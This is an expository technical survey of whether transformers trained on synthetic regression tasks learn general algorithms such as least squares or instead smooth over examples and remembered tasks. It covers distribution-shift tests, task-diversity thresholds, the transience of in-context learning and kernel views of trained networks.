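In one test, all the examples lay in a single orthant, a region in which every coordinate keeps a fixed sign (in two dimensions, a quadrant). The query input could have any signs, so it had about a one in a million chance of landing in the same orthant. The network's error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. These errors are higher than on prompts like those in training but far lower than those from averaging the three nearest examples, so the network was not simply averaging nearby examples.

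Another test added noise to the example answers. A least squares fit does worst when there are about as many examples as dimensions, because it then passes through every noisy answer exactly. It improves again with more examples. The network's error had the same kind of peak. Averaging the answers, as a kernel smoother does, should not produce this peak, because more examples only reduce the effect of the noise.

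Another test confined the inputs to 10 of the 20 dimensions. After ten examples, every further input is a combination of earlier ones, so a good method must correct for this redundancy, which a single gradient step cannot do. The network's error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20. It did less well when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, with the tenth direction having a hundredth of the variance of the first. In that case it matched least squares up to ten examples, but then its error levelled off, as it would if the fit were unfinished.

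Finally, they multiplied either the weight vector w or all the inputs by a constant. Both changes multiply the answers by that constant, and least squares stays exact under both. These are the network's errors after 40 examples:

| Factor | Weight vector scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

In all the other tests, Garg and colleagues kept the inputs at the average size of the training inputs. They concluded that the network had learned linear regression with some generality, which is fair for inputs of that size.

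### What a single linear layer tolerates

The network in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, is simple enough to show why the size of the inputs can matter more than the size of w. It has one layer of linear attention. After training on long prompts, its prediction for a query x is approximately

$$\hat{y} \approx x^\top \Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big)$$

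where M is the number of examples in the test prompt and Λ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The layer's weights store Λ⁻¹, and the prompt supplies only the average in brackets. If yᵢ = w · xᵢ and the prompt is long, that average is close to Sw, where S is the covariance of the prompt's own inputs. The prediction is then xᵀΛ⁻¹Sw.

When S equals Λ, the two cancel and the prediction is right for every w and every query, however distant. The layer therefore tolerates task shift and query shift, whereas a kernel smoother would not tolerate distant queries. But if the inputs grow by a factor of c, S becomes c²Λ and the prediction is c² times too large. For example, if a layer trained on one-dimensional inputs with variance 1 is given a long prompt from y = 2x whose inputs have variance 9, it predicts 54 instead of 6 at x = 3.

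Varying the inputs during training does not fix this layer's problem, because the layer can store only one matrix. Zhang and colleagues analyze a case in which each direction's variance is drawn anew for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Even with very long prompts, the trained layer's average prediction is a third of the right answer.

Deeper networks did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A GPT-2-type transformer trained on inputs with equal variances also succeeded when the variances changed at random around the same mean, but it failed when they multiplied those variances by 4 or 9. Training on random variances helped, although the network still did worse than least squares at a factor of 9.

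In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) shifted the test inputs instead of scaling them. They trained transformers on ten-dimensional inputs centred on zero, then tested them on inputs centred on 2 or 4 in every coordinate. A typical training input lies about 3.2 from the origin, and the shifted centres lie 6.3 and 12.6 away. For comparison, they trained networks without attention, which encode each example separately and average the encodings. The transformers' performance degraded less sharply under the smaller shift, but neither kind of network learned from its prompt under the larger one.

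Their theory helps explain why good training results guarantee so little here. They show that the model with the lowest possible squared error must agree with least squares or ridge regression on prompts the training distribution covers. Gaussian inputs can in principle fall anywhere, but prompts centred 12.6 from the origin are so improbable that errors on them barely affect the training loss. The architecture and optimiser therefore largely determine what the model does there.

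### Directions absent from training

Garg and colleagues trained on 20 dimensions and tested on 10. Hill and colleagues did the reverse and got a very different result. They trained a GPT-2-type transformer on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, with 40 examples per prompt and no restriction on w. They then tested it on inputs from the same subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, and from the full space.

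The network did well in the training subspace and much worse outside it, whereas least squares works in any subspace once the prompt has as many examples as there are dimensions. When Hill and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar components in one input, the network's error rose gradually with the unfamiliar share. Even on familiar prompts with enough examples to determine the answer, its error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares.

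Hill and colleagues tested whether the network was running least squares on the part of each input that lay in the training subspace and ignoring the rest. They projected the test inputs onto that subspace and fitted least squares to the projections. The resulting errors did not match the network's, so this explanation fails too.

The reported results are very similar when the weight vector w, instead of the inputs, came from a 10-dimensional subspace during training. Failure there is weaker evidence against a learned algorithm, because the best method for such training data ignores the other 10 directions and would therefore fail on functions that depend on them. Failure on the input test is also inconclusive. The network never saw inputs in the new directions during training, so the fault may lie in its first layer, before any regression procedure begins.

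Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the final vectors at the input positions and found the directions in which those vectors varied most. The top two directions were almost the same across familiar prompts, which they call a spectral signature. They used one group of familiar prompts to set a 95% range for this signature. The range included 94% of new familiar prompts and 19% of prompts from the unfamiliar subspace. For a network trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91% and 93%. Prompts with the signature also had lower error, so its absence could serve as a warning that a prompt is unfamiliar, though it does not identify which computation has broken.

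### Larger answers, unchanged inputs

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate breaks down on larger inputs, so a transformer's failure on unusual inputs does not rule out that it learned gradient descent. Changing only the targets is a stricter test. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, enlarges the targets by drawing the unknowns in its systems of equations from a wider distribution. The spread of the inputs stays the same, so one learning rate suits every system.

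When the scale changed tenfold, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of 10⁸. If its errors had grown in proportion to the scale, the squared error would have risen by a factor of 100, so the actual increase was a million times larger. A fixed number of gradient descent steps still reached about the same order of precision as before the change.

Adding layers did not make the transformer a precise solver either. Liu and colleagues trained networks of up to 64 layers, but going from 32 to 64 made very little difference. The best error was around 10⁻⁸, roughly a million times what gradient descent reaches on the same problems. One obstacle is multiplication, which every gradient step requires. Two-layer networks learned copying and linear maps to an error of 10⁻⁸, but eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplying pairs of numbers. Liu and colleagues also prove that a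 single layer with one softmax head cannot square its inputs exactly.

A gated convolution, an architecture that multiplies numbers directly, did much better than the transformers, but only after changes to its training. When trained to solve whole systems, it did as poorly as they did. The successful version was trained to output a single gradient. Its training adjusted the learning rate according to how well the gradients from different batches agreed, and averaged successive weight updates. The model's error fell to about 10⁻¹³. Applied repeatedly, it solved whole systems with an error 100,000 times lower than that of the best transformer, and its loss of accuracy on larger targets was 10,000 times smaller.

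The experimenters supplied much of the algorithm in this case, since the model computed gradients and ordinary code performed the updates. A linear attention model trained in the same way also reached an error of 10⁻¹³ on familiar problems, but it did nearly as badly as the transformer on larger targets, and its repeated updates eventually diverged. Even an error that small on familiar problems does not show that a model has learned the general formula.

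### Lines with larger coefficients

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, separate two definitions of in-context learning. Both require every prediction to be within a fixed tolerance of the right answer:

- In-distribution in-context learning requires this for functions, examples and queries from the training distribution, once the prompt has enough examples to determine the function.
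- Distribution-independent in-context learning requires it for every function in the class, every query, and every set of examples that determines the function.

In exact arithmetic, least squares meets the second definition for straight lines. No computer program strictly meets it, because rounding errors eventually exceed any fixed tolerance as the numbers grow. How soon and how badly a network fails is therefore more informative than the fact that it fails.

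Naim and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer transformer on noiseless polynomials of each degree from 1 to 6. They drew inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 for training, then widened only the coefficient range at test time. The table gives mean squared errors for degree 1, where each function is a line a + bx. The "always zero" and "clipped line" columns are expected values calculated from the distributions, and the other columns are measurements.

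| Coefficient range | Always zero | Clipped line | Transformer | Nadaraya–Watson | Polynomial kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.000009 | 0.023 | 0.000022 |
| ±2 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.000094 |
| ±3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.00021 |
| ±5 | 11 | 5.7 | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.00067 |
| ±10 | 44 | 32 | 27.06 | 2.75 | 0.0023 |

The transformer beats the smoother up to ±2 and loses to it from ±3 onwards. Queries stay between −1 and 1, among the examples, so the smoother never has to extrapolate. In every row, its error is 5% to 7% of the error from always predicting zero, and kernel ridge regression's is about 0.005%, so neither method gets worse relative to the size of the answers. The transformer's error, measured the same way, rises from 0.002% to 2% at ±2, 15% at ±3 and 65% at ±10.

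Naim and colleagues call this a cliff. The error grows more than 4,000-fold between ±1 and ±2, partly because the error at ±1 is tiny. The network's answers at ±2 are still good by most standards, and even at ±10 they are better than predictions that ignore the prompt.

The "clipped line" column is for a method that finds the line exactly and then cuts each coefficient back to the training range. The transformer's errors are lower but rise in a similar way. This shows that a method that favours functions like those in training can be exact on familiar lines and still fail in roughly this pattern, but it does not establish that the network clips coefficients.

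The other degrees gave similar results, with errors between 27 and 38 at ±10. Naim and colleagues also tried ten-dimensional inputs, with small random neural networks as the functions. On familiar prompts, the transformer's error was already 23% of the error from always predicting zero. It rose to 79% when the answers were ten times as large, and to 77% when the input range was only three times as wide.

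### The label-scale test

Widening the coefficient range brings in new functions as well as larger answers. To isolate size, Naim and colleagues took familiar prompts, multiplied every answer by α and measured

$$r(\alpha) = \frac{\text{mean size of predictions with scaled answers}}{\alpha \times \text{mean size of predictions with original answers}}$$

A proportional method scores 1 for every α. Least squares and kernel ridge regression stayed close to 1, but the transformer's score fell well below 1 as α grew, which means its predictions grew more slowly than the answers in the prompt.

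This result counts against both descriptions, because least squares, gradient descent from zero, and smoothers whose weights don't depend on the answers all make predictions that scale in proportion to the answers. It is compatible with methods that treat large answers differently from small ones.

Error can also rise on inputs that are no larger in magnitude than those in training. Naim and colleagues trained another network on inputs between 0 and 1, and its error rose sharply when they tested it on inputs between −1 and 0.

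### Saturation at the output

As a query moves far outside the training range, the transformer's predictions settle at fixed values, whatever the examples in the prompt. Part of the cause is the normalisation just before the output. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a vector of d numbers ends up with length at most √d, which is 16 for these networks. Learned scales γ and shifts β then adjust each number. If the output layer takes a dot product with a weight vector u, every prediction obeys

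$$|\hat{y}| \le \lVert u \rVert \left( \sqrt{d}\, \max_j |\gamma_j| + \lVert \beta \rVert \right)$$

No such network can follow a line indefinitely. The residual stream carries unnormalised values past the normalisation inside the network, so normalisation does not cause this limit.

The bound guarantees failure eventually, but it does not explain the errors in the table. When Naim and colleagues trained a network without the final normalisation, its error was 0.000004 at ±1, 0.63 at ±3 and 35.98 at ±10, the last slightly worse than the original network's. It also failed the label-scale test. The original network was therefore not computing a correct answer internally that was then cut off at the output.

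### Attention on fewer examples

Naim and colleagues' second explanation concerns attention. If the highest score at the query position exceeds all the others by at least Δ, the softmax gives that position a weight of at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

where n is the number of positions. With 81 positions and a gap of 5, one position gets at least 65% of the weight. To measure how many positions a head effectively uses, they computed 1/Σaⱼ² from its attention weights aⱼ. This equals n when the weights are equal and 1 when a single position has all the weight. They kept the examples familiar and drew queries from wider and wider ranges. In the first layer the average fell to about 1.8 positions at ±9.

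In a single softmax attention layer without normalisation or position codes, the output for a very large query x is x times a vector, plus a bounded remainder. The vector depends on the weights and the prompt length but not on the examples. If the correct answer grows as 2x for one prompt and as −2x for another of the same length, the layer cannot follow both.

Concentrated attention may well contribute to errors on distant queries, but the evidence that it causes the failure on larger coefficients is weak, because the measurement of 1.8 positions comes from the distant-query test. Flattening the trained network's attention increased its error on larger coefficients, from 27 to between 30 and 41 at ±10, depending on the degree of flattening. Networks trained from the start with flatter attention had an error of 30, as did networks with linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate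 it. A network with neither attention nor normalisation, which averages encodings of the examples, had an error of 42, so the failure does not depend on either mechanism.

### Attempted repairs

Longer training eventually stopped helping. Training on lines from selected directions in coefficient space made the network less accurate, even on lines like those it was trained on. Replacing the linear input and output maps with small neural networks changed little.

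Another repair was to divide the answers in each prompt by their scale and multiply the prediction by the same scale, which guarantees that predictions grow in proportion to the answers. This reduced the error on much larger coefficients, but at ±1 it raised the error from 0.000009 to 0.10, almost a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. Unfamiliar scale is part of the problem, but removing it did not reveal an accurate general method.

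The most successful change was to build the regression algorithm into the model. A transformer turned the inputs into 16 features without access to the target values, and an exact ridge regression then fitted the target values using those features. The error was 0.0007 at ±1 and 0.08 at ±10, close to the hundredfold growth of a proportional method. The features are still learned, so this design offers no guarantees on unfamiliar inputs, and the designer must know the right fitting method in advance.

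### How much the failures rule out

Outside the training distribution, these transformers use distant examples better than a fixed smoother would but handle changes of scale worse than least squares would, so they behave like neither. Defenders of the learned-algorithm account can still object to the test conditions.

The networks are small, typically with about ten million parameters. Garg and colleagues found that larger networks usually did better on shifted prompts, even when they gained little on familiar ones, but Liu and colleagues saw almost no benefit from doubling the depth to 64 layers. These error figures come from networks trained from scratch on synthetic functions, so they are not conclusive evidence of what a language model does with its prompt.

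The objection that the training data were too narrow is stronger. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses deep linear attention and finds that a network trained with a fixed input covariance learns a correction specific to that covariance. If the covariance is rotated at random between prompts, the network learns general gradient descent instead. Training can also favour a general method without any change in the data. In an example from *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), a linear transformer applies its layer repeatedly before it answers. Training it with more repetitions moved it towards a general gradient descent solver and improved its results on shifted problems, even though its error on problems from the training distribution was already zero.

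In Naim and colleagues' experiments, widening the training range made networks less accurate on small values. A network trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 at ±5, compared with 4.29 for the original network, but its error at ±1 was 0.01, about a thousand times the original's. A network trained on ±100 failed even within that range, probably because the targets had become too large and varied for the same training procedure.

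The evidence, including all the failures, also fits well with the view that the network runs an approximate algorithm with a limited working range. A network that multiplies accurately only for familiar numbers could carry out the steps of a real regression method and still fail the label-scale test. But this description predicts little until someone measures the range, which can't be found by checking that the network matches least squares on familiar prompts. Even the method may differ between training runs. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that one of its trained networks may not use normalisation to divide, although the intended design does, and suggests that several kinds of solver can produce the least squares answer.

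In Naim and colleagues' tests, networks trained on a wider range also worked over a wider range. The network trained on ±1 had about 2% of the error of always predicting zero when tested at ±2, and the one trained on ±5 had about 4% at ±10.

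## Averaging over remembered tasks versus learning a general rule

The number of functions in the training data matters as well as their range. Garg and colleagues never trained their network on the same function twice, but a network trained repeatedly on the same functions could memorise them. Memorising would work better on those functions than learning a general rule.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed list of M weight vectors and compared them with two ideal solutions. If every task comes from the list, the best estimate of the prompt's weight vector is

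$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert y - X w_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\lVert y - X w_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

where the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y lists their answers and σ² is the variance of the noise on the answers. If a task can instead be any vector from a standard Gaussian distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression,

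$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

which needs no list of tasks.

The first solution is a kernel smoother. Xwᵢ contains the answers that task i would have given to the prompt's inputs, and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ weights each task by how close those answers are to the actual ones. The smoother averages remembered tasks, whereas an ordinary smoother would average the answers in the prompt. The choice between smoothing and a learned algorithm therefore also arises at the training level, where the stored examples are whole tasks.

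In the small case with σ² = 0.25, a network that remembers only lines with slopes −1, 0 and 1 puts almost all the weight on slope 1, so it predicts 3 at x = 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 4/2.25 = 1.78 and predicts 5.33, a little below the correct 6 because its penalty shrinks the slope. If the remembered slopes were 1 and 3, they would fit the prompt equally well, and their average would give exactly 6. A smoother over tasks, like one over examples, can do well within the range of what it has stored but cannot predict outside that range.

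Ridge regression with this penalty also averages over tasks, weighted by fit, but it includes every possible weight vector, with a Gaussian prior. The two solutions therefore converge as the list of remembered tasks grows. In many dimensions the list must be very long, because a new task is otherwise unlikely to be close to any remembered one.

### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues used eight input dimensions, up to 16 noisy examples per prompt and an eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the task average, which is very good on training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew further, the network approached ridge regression much faster than the task average did, and it solved new tasks far better.

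Raventós and colleagues then kept each list of tasks fixed and trained on more prompts. With lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training favoured remembering the tasks, as expected. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks or more, it moved the network's predictions closer to those of ridge regression. They call the number of tasks at which this change occurs the task diversity threshold. Networks near the threshold had already seen thousands of prompts from each task, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn the list.

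Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had stored the tasks imprecisely, since blurred memories would cover some of the gaps between them. They replaced each listed task with a Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still outperformed this blurred average. They also tested the network on new tasks halfway between two listed ones. It matched the task average with 32 listed tasks, outperformed it with 1,024, and matched ridge regression with 32,768. Both tests examined only the network's outputs.

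The threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks as the number of dimensions increased from 8 to 32, which is modest growth given how quickly the space of possible tasks expands. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. The threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller network. Adding layers or widening the vectors raised it, as one would expect if a larger network can remember more.

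Above the threshold, the network succeeds on new tasks by not minimizing its training loss, which only averaging over the remembered tasks would do. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that how much accuracy is lost on training tasks depends on the type of learner. More task diversity narrowed the gap between training tasks and new ones for both types it studied. As the gap narrowed, the learner with a fixed measure of similarity became less accurate on its training tasks, while the one that learned its own features mainly improved on new tasks.

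### Training on part of a sphere

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same Gaussian distribution as the listed ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues tested a real task shift by leaving a region of tasks out of training. Their weight vectors had ten dimensions and length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around one pole. The cap's half-angle is the largest angle between the pole and any training task, so 90 degrees gives half the sphere and 180 degrees gives all of it.

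They trained networks on caps of 12 sizes, with 50 examples per prompt, and tested them on tasks at different angles from the pole. Networks trained on caps with half-angles below about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and badly outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the pole. When the answers contained noise with variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

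Goddard and colleagues found the switch at about the same angle in three dimensions as in ten, although a 120-degree cap covers only 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. Coverage alone therefore cannot explain the switch. Symmetry cannot explain it either, because networks trained on caps between 90 and 120 degrees still failed, even though every task outside such a cap is the exact opposite of one inside it. Using two or three layers instead of ten did not change the angle at which the switch occurred.

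The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training data averages over tasks in the cap, weighted by how well they fit the prompt. Given a task from outside the cap, its best possible estimate is the nearest task inside. With a 120-degree cap and a test task 175 degrees from the pole, the nearest task is 55 degrees away. The squared error is then about 0.85, only slightly below the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The transformers had low error there, which was possible only because training had not led them to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Even networks trained on 45-degree caps had some success outside the cap.

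Networks trained on caps of about 45 degrees or more also solved tasks whose weight vectors were shorter than 1, although every training task had length 1. Averaging over remembered tasks cannot explain this, because any average of tasks from a 45-degree cap has a component of at least 0.71 towards the pole, whereas a task of length 0.5 has a component of at most 0.5. This success was limited to shorter vectors, so it does not conflict with the failures on enlarged answers.

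Specialising also has advantages when examples are few. Networks trained on narrow caps then beat ordinary least squares on tasks from the cap, because they had learned in training roughly where the weight vector was. With many examples, the network trained on the narrowest cap did worse than least squares. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, although least squares reached zero error after ten noiseless examples and they did not.

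Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the cap size and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048). Networks trained on too few tasks could not solve new ones, even inside their cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could solve new tasks throughout the cap but not beyond it. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap could solve tasks on the far side of the sphere.

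A theory of which new tasks a network can solve exists for a simpler model. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analyse one layer of linear attention trained on weight vectors from two separate subspaces. With long prompts, it solves any task that combines directions from the two, even if no such combination occurred in training. For test tasks tilted out of the combined subspace by an angle θ, the error beyond the noise is

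$$q \sin^2\theta$$

where q is the number of dimensions in the combined subspace. A GPT-2-type transformer behaved in the same way in their experiments. This agrees with Hill and colleagues' finding that networks fail when the weight vector points in directions absent from training. It does not explain Goddard and colleagues' switch at 120 degrees, because even a narrow cap contains tasks that together span all ten dimensions.

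### When the general rule fades

A network that has learned to solve new tasks can lose the ability with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, each with a fixed label. A prompt contained eight labelled images followed by one to classify. Three of the eight shared the last image's class, so the network could either copy their label or recall it from its weights.

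Singh and colleagues used two tests to separate these strategies. For the copying test, they randomly relabeled the classes in each prompt as 0 or 1, so recall could not work. The recall test used prompts in which no image matched the last one, which left nothing useful to copy. Over up to 50 million training steps, accuracy on the copying test rose and then fell, while accuracy on the recall test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the decline in copying. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying accuracy peaked.

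More layers did not prevent this transience. It took longer with more classes, or when some classes were moderately more common than others. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the experiments ran, though the network then learned little or no recall. Applying the penalty only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image encoder also helped, but applying it only to attention did not. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying and recall compete for space in the network. Another account treats the trained network as a kernel machine over its training data.

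Copying the label of a matching image is a general rule because it works for new classes, but it is also a form of smoothing over the prompt. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give two ideal solutions for a similar classification task. Both are votes weighted by a Gaussian kernel, one over the labelled items in the prompt and the other over the items remembered from training.

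Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the two strategies inside two-layer transformers they trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the prompt, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities.

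Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. For counting, attention finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what came next. For recall, the network averages information from the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain. When they copied this vector from one sequence into another, the network predicted the second sequence as if it came from the first sequence's chain. The network therefore uses the identity of a remembered task to make its predictions.

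Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to recall without learning to count transitions. With more chains, they learned to count and later switched to recall, and the time before the switch grew steeply with the number of chains. Extrapolating from those times, Gibson and colleagues estimate that networks trained on more than roughly 7,000 chains would never switch. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a simpler setting, where test loss rises during training when task diversity is 10 but falls throughout when it is 100.

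### Fit against complexity

It may seem odd that a network learns the general rule at all if remembering the tasks gives a lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a balance between fit and complexity. They model the network's prediction as a mixture of the two ideal solutions, with weight 1/(1 + e^−η) on the remembered tasks, where

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

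Here N is the number of training steps and D is the number of tasks. ΔL is how much lower the remembered-task solution's loss is on the training data, and the last term measures how much more complex that solution is. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. A list of tasks takes more space as D grows, while the ridge formula stays the same length. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the model to trained networks.

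Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network favours the general rule. Evidence for the remembered tasks accumulates as N grows, and the two solutions have equal weight at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Adding tasks delays this point by making the list more complex and shrinking its advantage in loss. If α were 1/2, doubling the complexity term and halving the advantage would make the general rule last 16 times as long. Around N\*, the network's prediction falls between those of the two solutions. With equal weights, it would be 4.17 in the small case, halfway between 3 and 5.33.

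With three constants fitted jointly to each set of 11 training runs, the model closely reproduced the networks' predictions, with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression. It also correctly predicted that the time to transience would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The complexity estimate is rougher than these results suggest, since Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the general rule's estimated size by five to get a good fit in three classification settings. Networks with wider feed-forward layers remembered more, which the model captured as a smaller penalty on complexity.

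This account conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' view that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression with more training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks were approaching both ridge regression and the solution that averages over remembered tasks, and were approaching the second faster. Raventós and colleagues' measurements can still be right, because the networks did get closer to ridge regression. The two groups disagree about what would happen after much longer training, but neither trained networks that long at high task diversity.

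### How much data each solution needs

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, replace the fitted constants with a calculation. In their model, a topic is a set of probabilities for K words, and each document consists of T words drawn independently from one of D topics. A network that knows the topics can infer which one produced a document and use its probabilities. For a document on an unknown topic, the best prediction for word a after t words is

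$$\frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}$$

where C_a is the number of times the word has appeared so far. This rule needs only counts, so it works for any topic.

Specifying all the topics takes D(K − 1) numbers, which a learner has to estimate from the NT words in N training documents. Even an ideal learner's average loss per word exceeds that of a predictor that already knows the topics by about

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

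so remembering the topics pays off only when the training words clearly outnumber these parameters. The counting rule becomes worthwhile after about K²/(2TG) documents, where G is the average gain per word over guessing all words equally. The number of topics does not appear in this expression. With enough topics, counting therefore comes first and lasts over a range of corpus sizes that grows in proportion to D. With 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, for instance, it takes 128 documents to supply one training word per parameter, and twice as many with 1,024 topics.

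One-layer transformers matched these predictions closely without any fitted constants. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss on familiar topics against NT/DK, the curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided. The loss on new topics rose at the same point, as the networks specialised.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable as the corpus grows, unless something constrains the network or its training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that counting would last indefinitely above 7,000 chains, which is compatible with this conclusion because they attribute the threshold to how many chains the network can store. Cagnetta and Christensen also object to calling the specialised solution "memorising", since the network stores topics rather than documents and predicts new documents on those topics well.

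The same transformer architecture can end up averaging over remembered tasks or applying a general rule, depending on its training data and how long it trains. Model size and weight penalties also affect which of the two it does, so we can't predict this just from knowing that a model is a transformer.

It is hard to say where the boundary lies for language models. Singh and colleagues did not test any, but they point out that text has many rare words and very uneven word frequencies, both of which could delay transience. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks, so there is no obvious way to count them against a threshold.

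## The trained network as a kernel machine over its training data

Comparing a network with ideal predictors can show whether it averages over remembered tasks, but not how any one training example affects the answer to a new input. We can work that out from a single step of gradient descent. If a small step reduces the error on a training example xᵢ, it changes the output f at another input x by about

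$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, \ell'_i\; \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_i)$$

Here η is the learning rate and ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at xᵢ. For half the squared error, this derivative is the prediction minus the right answer. The vector ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. Training on xᵢ therefore moves the output at x most when the outputs at x and xᵢ depend strongly on the same weights.

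The dot product acts as a measure of similarity between two inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave it its name:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

This kernel normally changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Training on squared error until no error remains then gives

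$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}\,(y - f_0(X))$$

where f₀ is the network before training, k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs X, K holds the similarities among the training inputs, and y lists their answers. This is kernel ridge regression with no penalty, applied to the training set instead of the prompt. Such a network is a kernel machine, since training adds to its initial output a fitted weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

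A kernel machine is not necessarily a smoother. For the model f(x) = wx, the gradient with respect to w is x, so the kernel is the dot product of the inputs. Trained on the three examples from the small case, this model predicts 6 at x = 3.

### When the kernel stays fixed

A fixed kernel describes training only if the output changes almost linearly with the weights, so that the gradients stay close to their initial values. A network with two weights, f(x) = abx, shows when this happens. Its kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. Suppose b starts at 0 and the network has to learn a slope of 1. If a starts at 10, b rises only to about 0.1, and a² + b² goes from 100 to 100.02. If a starts at 0.1, both weights end up near 1, and a² + b² goes from 0.01 to 2.

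Suppose the network has a second input, with its own pair of weights, that is unrelated to the answer. In the network that started at 0.1, the second input's coefficient stays at 0.01, so the trained kernel gives the relevant input 200 times as much weight as the second, which is feature learning. The network that started at 10 gives the two inputs almost equal weight before and after training.

### The path kernel

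Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a much stronger claim that does not require a fixed kernel. Adding up the effects of infinitely small training steps gives

$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$$

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. This holds for any differentiable network, whatever its architecture. Domingos then defines the path kernel as the integral of K_t over training and rewrites the sum as

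$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i\, K_{\text{path}}(x, x_i)$$

The coefficient aᵢ is an average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ), so it depends on the query x. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark, and *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) describes it as a limitation. An ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients, which restrict the functions it can represent. If the coefficients may vary with x, any function g can be written in this form. With m training examples, choosing aᵢ = (g(x) − f₀(x)) / (m K_path(x, xᵢ)) gives g(x) wherever the kernel is not zero.

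The path kernel also depends on every set of weights the network passes through during training, so nobody can compute it beforehand. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes the assumption of infinitely small steps, but its method still has to follow the actual training path and produces a separate kernel machine for each step. The formula can attribute a prediction to training examples afterwards, but it is little help in predicting what the network will do on an unfamiliar input.

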